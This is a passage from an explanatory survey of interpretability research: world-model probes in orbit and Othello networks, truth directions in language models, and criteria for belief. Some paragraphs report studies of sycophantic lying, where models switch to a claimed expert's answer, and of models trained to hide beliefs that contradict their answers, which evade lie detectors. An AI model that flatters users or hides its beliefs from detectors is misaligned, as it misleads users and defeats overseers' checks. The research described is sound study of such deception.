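Fine-tuning changes the network, so a poor result afterwards could mean that the knowledge was never there or that fine-tuning destroyed it. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that it was destroyed. They repeated the orbit experiment, but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to one of its later layers. On systems unlike those in the training data, the probe's force predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had made force much easier to read. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's predictions were nearly the reverse of the true forces, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away.

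Internò and colleagues found that the units most altered by fine-tuning tracked speed and distance less well than before. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This description fits the test on our own solar system, which has only one star, but it fits the other force test less well, because Vafa and colleagues say they drew its stars' masses from a range of 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's.

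The probe's output also does not fully match Newton's law. When Internò and colleagues ran a symbolic regression on it, the best formula was 0.1/*r*² plus an extra term made of sines, and in one of the simpler candidates the force increased with distance. For Venus the correlation was only about 0.4, and for Uranus the strength of the force was off by about 70 percent.

These findings are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues because the two tests measure different things. Internò and colleagues fitted their probe to thousands of trajectories and found that force is decodable from the activations. Vafa and colleagues gave the network a handful of examples and found that it did not use whatever force information it had to learn from them. The second test is closer to what people usually mean by understanding gravity, but its result depends on the details of fine-tuning. Neither test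 shows whether the network uses force when it predicts the next position.

The evidence therefore shows only that the network can predict orbits like those it was trained on, and that its activations contain an approximate, linearly readable record of the force. Nobody has shown that it has learned a general law relating force to mass and distance, or can apply one to a new task.

Liu thinks it is a mistake to require the network to learn Newton's law. People can judge where a ball will land without solving equations, and he thinks a network that continues ellipses also has a world model, though a different one. Nothing in the training favoured forces over ellipses. Even the simulator that Vafa and colleagues wrote placed each planet by solving Kepler's equation, which gives its position on the ellipse without calculating the force at each step. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks,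 including chaotic motion, where there is no ellipse to continue and a network would need something closer to Newton's method to predict well.

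## Othello: a board inside a network that saw only moves

A board game is a cleaner test of what a network has learned than planetary orbits are, because the moves so far determine the position exactly and a short program can compute it. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello to test whether a network given only lists of moves also keeps track of the board.

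In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Discs never leave the board, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but it doesn't directly show who owns each disc, because a disc can change colour many times.

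### Legal moves from lists of moves

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The tokens are arbitrary labels, like the word tokens in a language model. Nothing in the input indicates that C5 is next to D5, that there are two players, or that discs change colour. The network is trained only to predict the next move.

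Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. In games held back from training, the move that the championship version rated most likely was illegal 5.17 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent for the random-game version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network.

Memorized games cannot explain this. Black has four possible opening moves: C5, D6, E3 and F4. Li and colleagues generated a new training set without any games that start with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on this set still chose an illegal move only 0.02 percent of the time in games it could not have seen. The network receives only moves, so these sequences were new to it even though some of the positions they produce can also arise from other openings.

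### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues next trained a probe for each square to report from the activations whether it was black, white or empty. They tried linear probes and then small neural networks with two layers. The lowest error rates in any layer, in percent, were:

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
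| Non-linear | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

A linear probe on the untrained network had an error rate of 26.7 percent, while always answering "empty" would be wrong 53 percent of the time. An error rate of 26.7 percent is therefore not evidence that a network has learned to represent the board. Even random weights preserve some record of which tokens came in, and a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would be wrong about 26 percent of the time. Linear probes did only slightly better than this on the trained networks. Non-linear probes did much better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a form that is "nonlinear in an essential way".

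They then tested whether the network uses what the probe reads. For example, suppose a game starts with Black on D4 and E5, and White on E4 and D5. Black plays C5, which traps D5 and turns it black. White now has one disc, on E4, and can play C4, C6 or E6. A researcher then changes the activations until the probe reports that D4 is white. On that altered board, White could play B6, C6, D6, E6 or F6, but not C4. If the network's predictions depend on the board the probe reads, they should change to match. No legal game leads to the altered board, so the network cannot have learned the legal moves for that board from examples.

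Li and colleagues made such an edit by changing the activations in small steps that raised the probability the probe assigned to the new colour. They edited the activations at the latest move in the list, from the fourth layer to the last. Editing a single layer was not enough, because later layers also use information from before the edit. In one example, the layer after the edit restored the disc's original colour.

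The researchers scored each edit against the legal moves on the altered board. They took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 altered boards that legal play could reach, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 that it could not.

### Black and white, mine and yours

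The linear probes had failed because of their labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the same network but relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

In the example game, White now replies with C4, which traps D4 and turns it white. Three of the squares change as follows:

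| Square | After Black's C5, White to move | After White's C4, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, "yours" | white, "yours" |
| D5 | black, "yours" | black, "mine" |
| E4 | white, "mine" | white, "yours" |

D5 stays black but changes from "yours" to "mine", while D4 changes colour and remains "yours". Suppose the network holds a number *m* for each square, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and a number *t* for the turn, which is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A linear probe for "mine" only has to read *m*, but the colour is the product *m* × *t*, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. For D5, both numbers change from −1 to +1, so the product stays +1.

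No weighted sum of *m* and *t* can separate black from white with a threshold, because the colour depends on whether the two numbers have the same sign, as in Turcotte's second data set. A two-layer probe can separate them, for example by computing max(0, *m* + *t*) + max(0, −*m* − *t*), which is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. A code of this kind would therefore produce the results Li and colleagues found.

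In the best layer, linear probes using the new labels classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly. With the old labels, Nanda and colleagues' linear probes never did better than 75.0 percent, and non-linear ones reached 98.7 percent. Some of the network's attention components draw only on the current player's moves and others only on the opponent's, which also fits the new labels. Nanda and colleagues point out that this code suits a game with the same rules for both sides. A network that coded the discs by colour would have to learn each rule twice, once for Black and once for White.

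The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer, rather than adjusting the activations many times. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner this way, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

The earlier scores correctly measured how well a linear probe could read colours, but they did not show that the board had no linear code, because the network might use categories that the researchers had not thought to try. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They illustrate it with an imaginary network that computes gravity and has a unit equal to the square of the distance between two objects. The unit encodes distance squared linearly but distance non-linearly, so whether the code is called linear depends on which quantity a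 researcher starts with. The same doubt applies to any failed probe, including those for pawn concepts in AlphaZero.

### How much of the score comes from the probe

A more flexible probe is less sensitive to the choice of labels, but its high scores are harder to interpret. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Li and colleagues' non-linear probe might have computed the board rather than read it from the network. If the network uses the code described above, the probe did compute part of the board, because it had to combine ownership with whose turn it was to get each disc's colour.

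Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Suppose a probe identifies each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For the control task, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might be a verb wherever it occurs. They then train the same kind of probe on these labels. Because the labels have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

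selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 95 percent on real parts of speech and 90 percent on randomly assigned ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the activations make grammar easy to read. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that were about as accurate. They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

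Control tasks also have problems. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that random labels make a rather trivial task that doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best strategy is simply to memorize each word's label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48 percent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective probe tested, but another of the study's tests suggested the opposite.

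Li and colleagues used an untrained network as their control. Its activations contain information about the moves, but the non-linear probe could do little more with them than tell empty squares from occupied ones. The probe therefore cannot compute the board from just any record of the moves, but training may still have put the moves into a more convenient form and left the probe to compute the last steps.

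Another way to judge a score is to ask how well simpler information would do. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures each score against a floor, which is the accuracy that a predictor reaches from limited information about the input. For Othello, the richest set of limited information included who had placed each disc and how long ago, but no changes of colour. In the example game, a record without colour changes would still have D4 as black and D5 as white, and both would be wrong. Even so, a predictor with this information was right for 80 percent of squares. The ceiling is 100 percent, because the moves determine the board. Garg then calculates

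share of the gap closed = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The linear probe for colours scored about 74 percent, which is below the floor (−0.30), so a record of who placed each disc is enough to explain its accuracy. Garg's non-linear probe for colours scored 89 percent and closed 45 percent of the gap. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99 percent against a floor of 81 and closed 92 percent. The last result is much stronger evidence that the network works out the colour changes, because a linear probe can only add up weighted activations and cannot replay the game.

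### What an edit can show

Even a selective probe with a high score shows only that the information is decodable. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the limitations of probing, and Li and colleagues followed its recommendation to test for a causal role as well. In their edits and those of Nanda and colleagues, changing one square altered the predicted moves as the rules of Othello require, even on boards that cannot occur in play. This is strong evidence that the network uses the information that the probes read.

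The edits leave open how much the network normally relies on the board, though. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers may survive the edit, or that later layers may undo it. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, edited all eight layers and warn that this may be a stronger intervention than necessary. Such a strong edit shows that the board information can control the output, but it may exaggerate how much that information usually affects it.

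The network may have other ways to find legal moves. In positions from about the middle of the game onward, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet edits to the internal board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may use several methods at once, or make an initial prediction in its early layers and correct it with the board later.

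In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) repeated the editing experiment using only edits that changed the set of legal moves. If an edit leaves the legal moves unchanged, success and failure look the same. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether the network uses the colour of a disc that doesn't affect the next move.

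A successful edit also doesn't establish what in the network carries the representation. Linear probes describe the board with 192 separate directions, one for each pairing of a square with a state. Lee and colleagues trained a different probe that learns a vector for each square, a vector for each of the three states, and a common way of combining them. It was also 99 percent accurate, used 58 percent as many parameters, and produced edits that worked about as well. The separate directions may therefore be partial descriptions of a more orderly structure.

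A direction's content can also be uncertain. Nanda and colleagues found that the "empty" direction for a square is nearly the opposite of the signal the first layer passes on when someone plays there. The direction could mean that the square is empty, or that the square's token has not yet appeared in the list of moves. These are equivalent in every legal game, so researchers cannot distinguish them using probes or edits on ordinary games.

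### Boards or sets of legal moves

Vafa and colleagues applied their inductive bias probe to networks trained on Othello and found that the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

Othello-GPT's training helps explain this. Suppose White can play A1 because black discs on B1 and C1 lie between that square and a white disc on D1. If C1 were white, A1 would still be legal, because White would still trap B1. The colour of C1 may matter later in the game, though.

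This result doesn't contradict the probes and edits, because Othello-GPT can contain the board and use it to predict moves, but rely on something else when it learns a new task from a few examples. As with the orbits, fine-tuning may also have damaged some of what the network had learned.

The training games also affect the result. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a study by Vafa and colleagues that compared a network trained on championship games with one trained on random games. The championship network could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Probes had shown a similar difference, with error rates of 9.4 percent for the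 championship network and 1.7 percent for the random one. Expert games are fewer and cover a narrower range of positions, so a network can predict them fairly well without a reliable board. Claims about "the board in Othello-GPT" therefore apply mainly to the version trained on random games.

### Many local rules

Othello-GPT has eight layers, but a game can last 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that computing the board one move at a time, as an ordinary program does, would take as many layers as there are moves. The network must therefore compute many of the discs' colour changes in parallel.

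The network could do this with many rules that each cover a small part of the board. One rule might count D4 as captured if a player has just moved to C4 and there are discs on D4 and E4. This gives the right answer in the example game, where E4 is white, but would be wrong if E4 were black, so other rules would have to correct it. Studies of individual units support this idea. Cao and colleagues cite two. One found a unit in an early layer that responds to a capturing move and updates the captured discs. The other found many units in layers 5 and 6 that detect whether a move would trap discs. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), researchers have found linear codes for the board even in single-layer transformers, although the codes grow stronger with depth.

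Local rules concern how the network computes the board, not whether it has one, though they are sometimes taken as evidence against a world model. They count against the stronger claim that the network has learned the rules of Othello as a person would state them, in a form that applies equally to every square. A collection of local rules should also fail in unusual positions, and there are signs of this. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1 percent at move 58. Garg found that the network's top choice was legal 99.94 percent of the time overall but 98.67 percent after a player had missed a turn, an event the list of moves doesn't mark.

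### Replications with other networks and rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, retrained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, each model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time. When these models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 2.8 to 6.2 percent. The two-move error rate was 21.9 to 37.2 percent for models trained on championship games.

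Because probes can pick up spurious correlations, Yuan and Søgaard instead compared the models' activations with each other. They found that a linear mapping could closely match one model's activations to another's, and they consider this stronger evidence for a board than the earlier probes. But the comparison measures agreement between models, which could also come from shared statistics about the moves, so the probes and edits test for a board more directly.

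Chawla and colleagues changed the rules of Othello so that, in one variant, a player who traps a long line of discs captures only the two at its ends. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" also worked for this game. In a network trained on a mixture of this game and ordinary Othello, the edits for one game worked nearly as well on the other, so the network seems to encode both boards in much the same way.

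The same list of moves can lead to different boards under the two sets of rules. Chawla and colleagues found that a few components in the fourth and fifth layers determine which game's rules the network's predictions follow. They took lists that were legal in both games and measured the probability the network gave to next moves that were legal in only one. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48 percent of that probability. Changing the activations of those components raised this share to 68 percent or lowered it to 1 percent, depending on the direction of the change. Most earlier edits had changed the state of the board, whereas this one changed the rules applied to it.

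## Truth in language models: from a readable signal to a claim of knowledge

The moves of an Othello game determine the board, so researchers can check a probe's output using the rules. The truth of a sentence depends on the world, and people may repeat a false sentence thousands of times. Many believe, for example, that Sydney rather than Canberra is the capital of Australia. Probes can still separate true sentences from false ones using the activations of many language models. Some researchers infer that a model knows the truth even when it outputs something false, but a good probe score is only a first step towards showing this.

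### Searching for truth without labels

To train an ordinary truth probe, people have to label sentences as true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted a method for questions people can't check. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and that one trained to please them may output errors they don't notice. Instead of labels, their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

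They start with a question such as "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" and run it through the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions, and likewise for "No", to stop the probe from simply detecting the last word. A linear probe then gives each version a number between 0 and 1, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training minimizes the average, over all questions, of

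*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second penalizes a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.4 and "No" 0.6, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4² = 0.16. At 0.01 and 0.99, the total falls to 0.0001. The total is also 0.0001 at 0.99 and 0.01, which would wrongly imply that Sydney is the capital, because the formula does not include the correct answers. Burns and colleagues therefore had to decide afterwards which end of the scale meant "true", and they chose the one that gave the higher accuracy.

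Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features of a language model would be consistent in the way truth is.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe can fit the formula perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe has zero loss if it gives the two versions of a question 1 and 0 when the question has an even number of words, and 0 and 1 when it has an odd number. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can compute the property, so they also ran experiments.

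In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each prompt. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) did no better than chance on the reviews, and many of its probes perfectly separated the prompts by which word had been added. In another experiment, the prompt reported what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes followed Alice's opinion, though Farquhar and colleagues point out that they may only have detected whether the word she used matched the proposed answer. Probes trained with labels still worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews, but consistency alone could not distinguish it from more prominent properties.

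In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS on plain sentences and their negations, using a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. The loss was very low, but accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent. In the last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for those with one. It had mostly learned to detect "not", although the subtraction step should have prevented this.

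### Negation and the direction of truth

Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar weakness in probes trained with labels. Following Azaria and Mitchell's method, they trained small neural networks on sentences about animals, cities, companies and other topics, and tested them on scientific facts. The probes were right about 82 percent of the time. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37 to 41 percent of the time, worse than guessing. A probe unaffected by "not" would have given the same answers as before and scored about 18 percent, so the negation had some effect, but far too little. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training set raised accuracy to only 53 to 60 percent.

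Marks and Tegmark designed the datasets in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) to expose such problems. Some datasets each use one simple template, with sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Others negate these sentences or join two of them with "and" or "or". They tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

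Marks and Tegmark tested whether their truth probes only measured how probable the text was. For the city sentences, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability assigned by the largest model. For the negated sentences, the correlation was −0.63, because the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". They then trained other probes to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that states no facts. Where truth and probability conflicted, these probes did worse than chance at recognizing true sentences, so the truth probes must have been using something more than probability.

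Their preferred probe takes the average activation μ⁺ for true sentences and the average μ⁻ for false ones, and uses the difference θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ as the "truth direction". In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified over 95 percent of the Spanish translations. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for city sentences was opposite to the direction for their negations in the early layers, at right angles to it further on, and aligned with it in later layers.

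Marks and Tegmark next tested whether the model uses these directions. They gave it two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to label. They then added θ to the activations at the end of a false sentence, or subtracted it for a true one, and measured how far the model's preference for TRUE over FALSE moved. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model treated false sentences exactly like true ones, or the reverse. Suppose the preference averages −0.6 for false sentences and +0.6 for true ones, and the edit raises the first figure to +0.42. The effect is (0.42 + 0.6) / (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.85. The results were:

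| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City sentences | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City sentences and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Number comparisons ("larger" and "smaller") | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the largest model, a direction learned from numbers changed how the model labelled Spanish words, which is good evidence that the model uses a signal common to both topics. The last row is harder to explain, because a direction learned from text that is neither true nor false also had large effects. This may be because truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish sentences, but Marks and Tegmark leave the question open. The prompt also called for a true-or-false label, so the experiment doesn't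 show that the model uses this signal when it writes ordinary text.

### New topics, phrasings and models

Later studies mostly report a score called AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false example above every true one scores 0.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) confirms that how well probes handle negation depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on them from the fourth layer on, but between the fourth and tenth layers they scored about 0 on the negated versions. In the middle layers they did well on both. This doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since they took activations from near the end of the network.

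Evidence on whether truth probes work on new topics at first looked contradictory. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes for three models generally failed on tasks they were not trained on. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and topic-specific truth directions, and that a probe trained on one topic picks up a mixture of them. They used sentences that are true by definition, observation or logic, in fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") or in ethics. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, a probe trained on any of these five kinds worked well on the others.

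The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two further sets. In one, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction. In the other, the model first answered a science question, then received it again from an invented user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and preferred a particular answer. Ying and colleagues called it "sycophantic lying" when the model switched to the user's answer. A probe trained on all the sets together did well on every one, so a common direction exists, but probes trained on a single topic miss it.

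Calling the switch "lying" assumes that the model still held its first answer to be true. A person who defers to an expert may simply have changed their mind, and if something similar happened in the model, the truth probe was right not to detect a falsehood. Ying and colleagues found that probes for factual truth detected these switches better before the models were trained as chat assistants, with scores of 0.74 before and 0.62 after for the 70-billion-parameter model. They suggest that this training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of falsehood inside the model, which may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

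A change of format reduces the performance of truth probes less. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), probes trained on plain sentences in two recent models scored 0.92 and 0.99 at distinguishing true from false sentences presented as chat.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) gave lie detectors a harder test, using 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict their answers. Cooney checked for these beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Among 31 ordinary models that were only prompted to lie, the detectors worked better on the more capable ones. On the 13 trained models, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident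 claims about what a model believes.

### Right in the activations, wrong in the answer

Burns and colleagues offered an early example of activations that were more accurate than the output. They put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, hoping that the model would imitate the mistakes. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's output fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS, which reads answers from the activations, rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, according to a footnote, so the unfamiliar prompt may have disrupted the output rather than led the model to copy errors despite knowing the answers.

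Orgad and colleagues (2024) used the idea as the title of their paper, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. According to *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), this is one of several studies in which probes detected a model's own false answers well, as long as the questions resembled the ones used in training. Ying and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that such probes failed on other tasks.

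*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* trained probes on ready-made true and false sentences and applied them to answers that models had produced. The signal did not always match whether an answer was correct, but it helped predict whether the model would later retract the answer. The study therefore interprets the signal as the model's own judgement, which may be mistaken. The link with retraction suggests that the signal matters for what the model does next.

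There are three main explanations for cases where a probe finds the right answer in a model's activations but the model outputs a wrong one. The first is that the model has the answer but something prevents it from reaching the output, as may happen with letter counts. This explanation is most convincing when the probe also works on new topics and editing the signal changes the model's answer.

The second is that only the probe, not the model, has learned the answer. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster makes excellent predictions by reversing every tip, but the uncle doesn't share those opinions and keeps buying the wrong shares. Simple probes and control tasks limit how much a probe can work out by itself, but they don't rule out this case, because even a simple probe can reverse a signal by changing its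 sign. Researchers also have to show that the model acts on the signal in the way the probe reads it.

The third explanation is that the signal tracks something close to truth, such as what people would assert. Levinstein and Herrmann list several candidates, including "true and commonly believed" and "socially acceptable to assert". False but widely believed sentences, like "Sydney is the capital of Australia", could separate truth from popular opinion, but most data sets contain few of them because researchers prefer uncontroversial sentences that they can label with confidence. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish truth from common belief.

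Farquhar and colleagues expect a model to track many people's beliefs, because knowing what a political group or culture believes helps predict what its members write. These beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth. Some evidence suggests that models represent these beliefs separately from the truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports a separate direction for falsehoods that people of a past era believed, nearly at right angles to the truth direction. It also warns that its truth probe may measure coherence or likelihood.

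Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how a truth signal could arise from text prediction alone. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that detects that the preceding text is false can better predict what comes next. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones. However, a popular mistake that appears mostly in otherwise reliable text might well be grouped with the true statements.

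### Four conditions for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** requires the state to be mostly right about things the model should be able to get right. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where it makes sense to start with whether there are chairs in the room before moving on to monetary policy. Truth probes easily meet this requirement on simple facts. Ying and colleagues' probes scored above 0.95 on the kinds of examples they were trained on.

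**Coherence** requires the state to be logically consistent and not depend on wording. If "Seven is larger than two" counts as true, so should "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", and the same way of reading the state should work for sentences joined with "and" or "or". The evidence is mixed but improving. Probes fail on negated sentences at some layers but not others, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that more complex sentences require probing later layers. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models' answers pass consistency checks more often, but these checks test the models' output, not a particular internal state.

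**Uniformity** requires one way of reading the state to work for every subject, so that researchers can read a model's beliefs where nobody knows the right answer. The five kinds of truth come close to meeting this condition. The probe that handled everything is less helpful than it sounds, because Ying and colleagues had to train it on labelled examples of every kind, including the switched answers, and there would be no such examples for a new kind of falsehood.

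**Use** requires the model to rely on the state as it would on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple to take out in the rain. If an edit to the state pushes "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend the newspaper instead of the umbrella. This test requires much more than labelling sentences TRUE or FALSE.

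Ying and colleagues came closer to this by editing an 8-billion-parameter model while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Edits along topic-specific truth directions raised the ratio of the two by about 5 percent on average, while edits along the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent. These effects are small and hard to compare, because the general direction came partly from the sycophancy data, which have little to do with factual questions.

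Still, the result suggests a problem for the idea of a single belief state. The direction that best meets the uniformity condition may be one the model barely uses, while the directions it does use each cover a limited range of topics. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of specific ones, which a probe can read but the model does not use as a whole. Marks and Tegmark's experiment with numbers and Spanish words supports the opposite view, at least for simple statements in a large model. The evidence for accuracy is strong and the evidence for coherence is reasonable, but no study has yet shown a single state that is both uniform and used across a wide range of tasks.

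### From belief to knowledge

On some views, a state that met all four conditions might still not be a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that beliefs also require stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but inconclusive evidence that the models have such dispositions. It is hard to tell whether a model has stable dispositions if it gives one answer to an anonymous user and another to a user with a PhD, although people also change their answers when an expert disagrees.

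A belief must be true to count as knowledge, so nobody can know that Sydney is the capital of Australia. But someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock has a true belief and still doesn't know the time, because the clock was right by luck. Many philosophers therefore hold that knowledge also requires good reasons, or a reliable connection between the belief and the fact.

Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions don't include this requirement. They considered asking whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its training text, but chose accuracy because it is much easier to test and better explains why models succeed. Farquhar and colleagues use "knowledge" more loosely still, as shorthand for information about the world that a model's weights encode. In this sense, a model that reliably answers "Canberra" knows the capital of Australia.

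In the stricter sense, it matters whether the internal state that marks "Canberra" as true depends on reliable sources or only on what the text repeats most often. Learning from what people write doesn't disqualify the model, since most people learned the capital of Australia the same way. Probing a finished model on "Canberra" can't show which of the two the state depends on, because the statement is both true and widely repeated. Researchers could test this by training models on texts in which a few reliable sources contradict many unreliable ones, then checking whether the truth signal follows the reliable sources or the more frequent claims.

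## Neurons and dictionary features: the parts of a learned representation

Researchers who train a truth probe choose a property first and then search the activations for it. Others first ask what parts a layer's activations consist of, and then what each part stands for. The obvious candidates for these parts are the layer's units, which these researchers usually call neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by analyzing their parts, began with neurons, largely gave up on them for several years, and partly returned to them in 2026.

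Researchers stopped treating neurons as the basic parts of a representation because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in Inception v1, an image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If most neurons are polysemantic, a list of what each one responds to explains very little.

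### Three properties in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which a network stores more properties than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer with only two activations has to record whether a photograph contains a cat, a car or a lamp. The network can give each property its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

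cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), lamp = (−0.5, −0.87).

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions for whatever the photograph contains. To check for a cat, a later unit multiplies each activation by the matching number in the cat direction and adds the results. The readings for four kinds of photograph are:

| Photograph contains | Activations | Cat reading | Car reading | Lamp reading |
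|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A cat | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A cat and a car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
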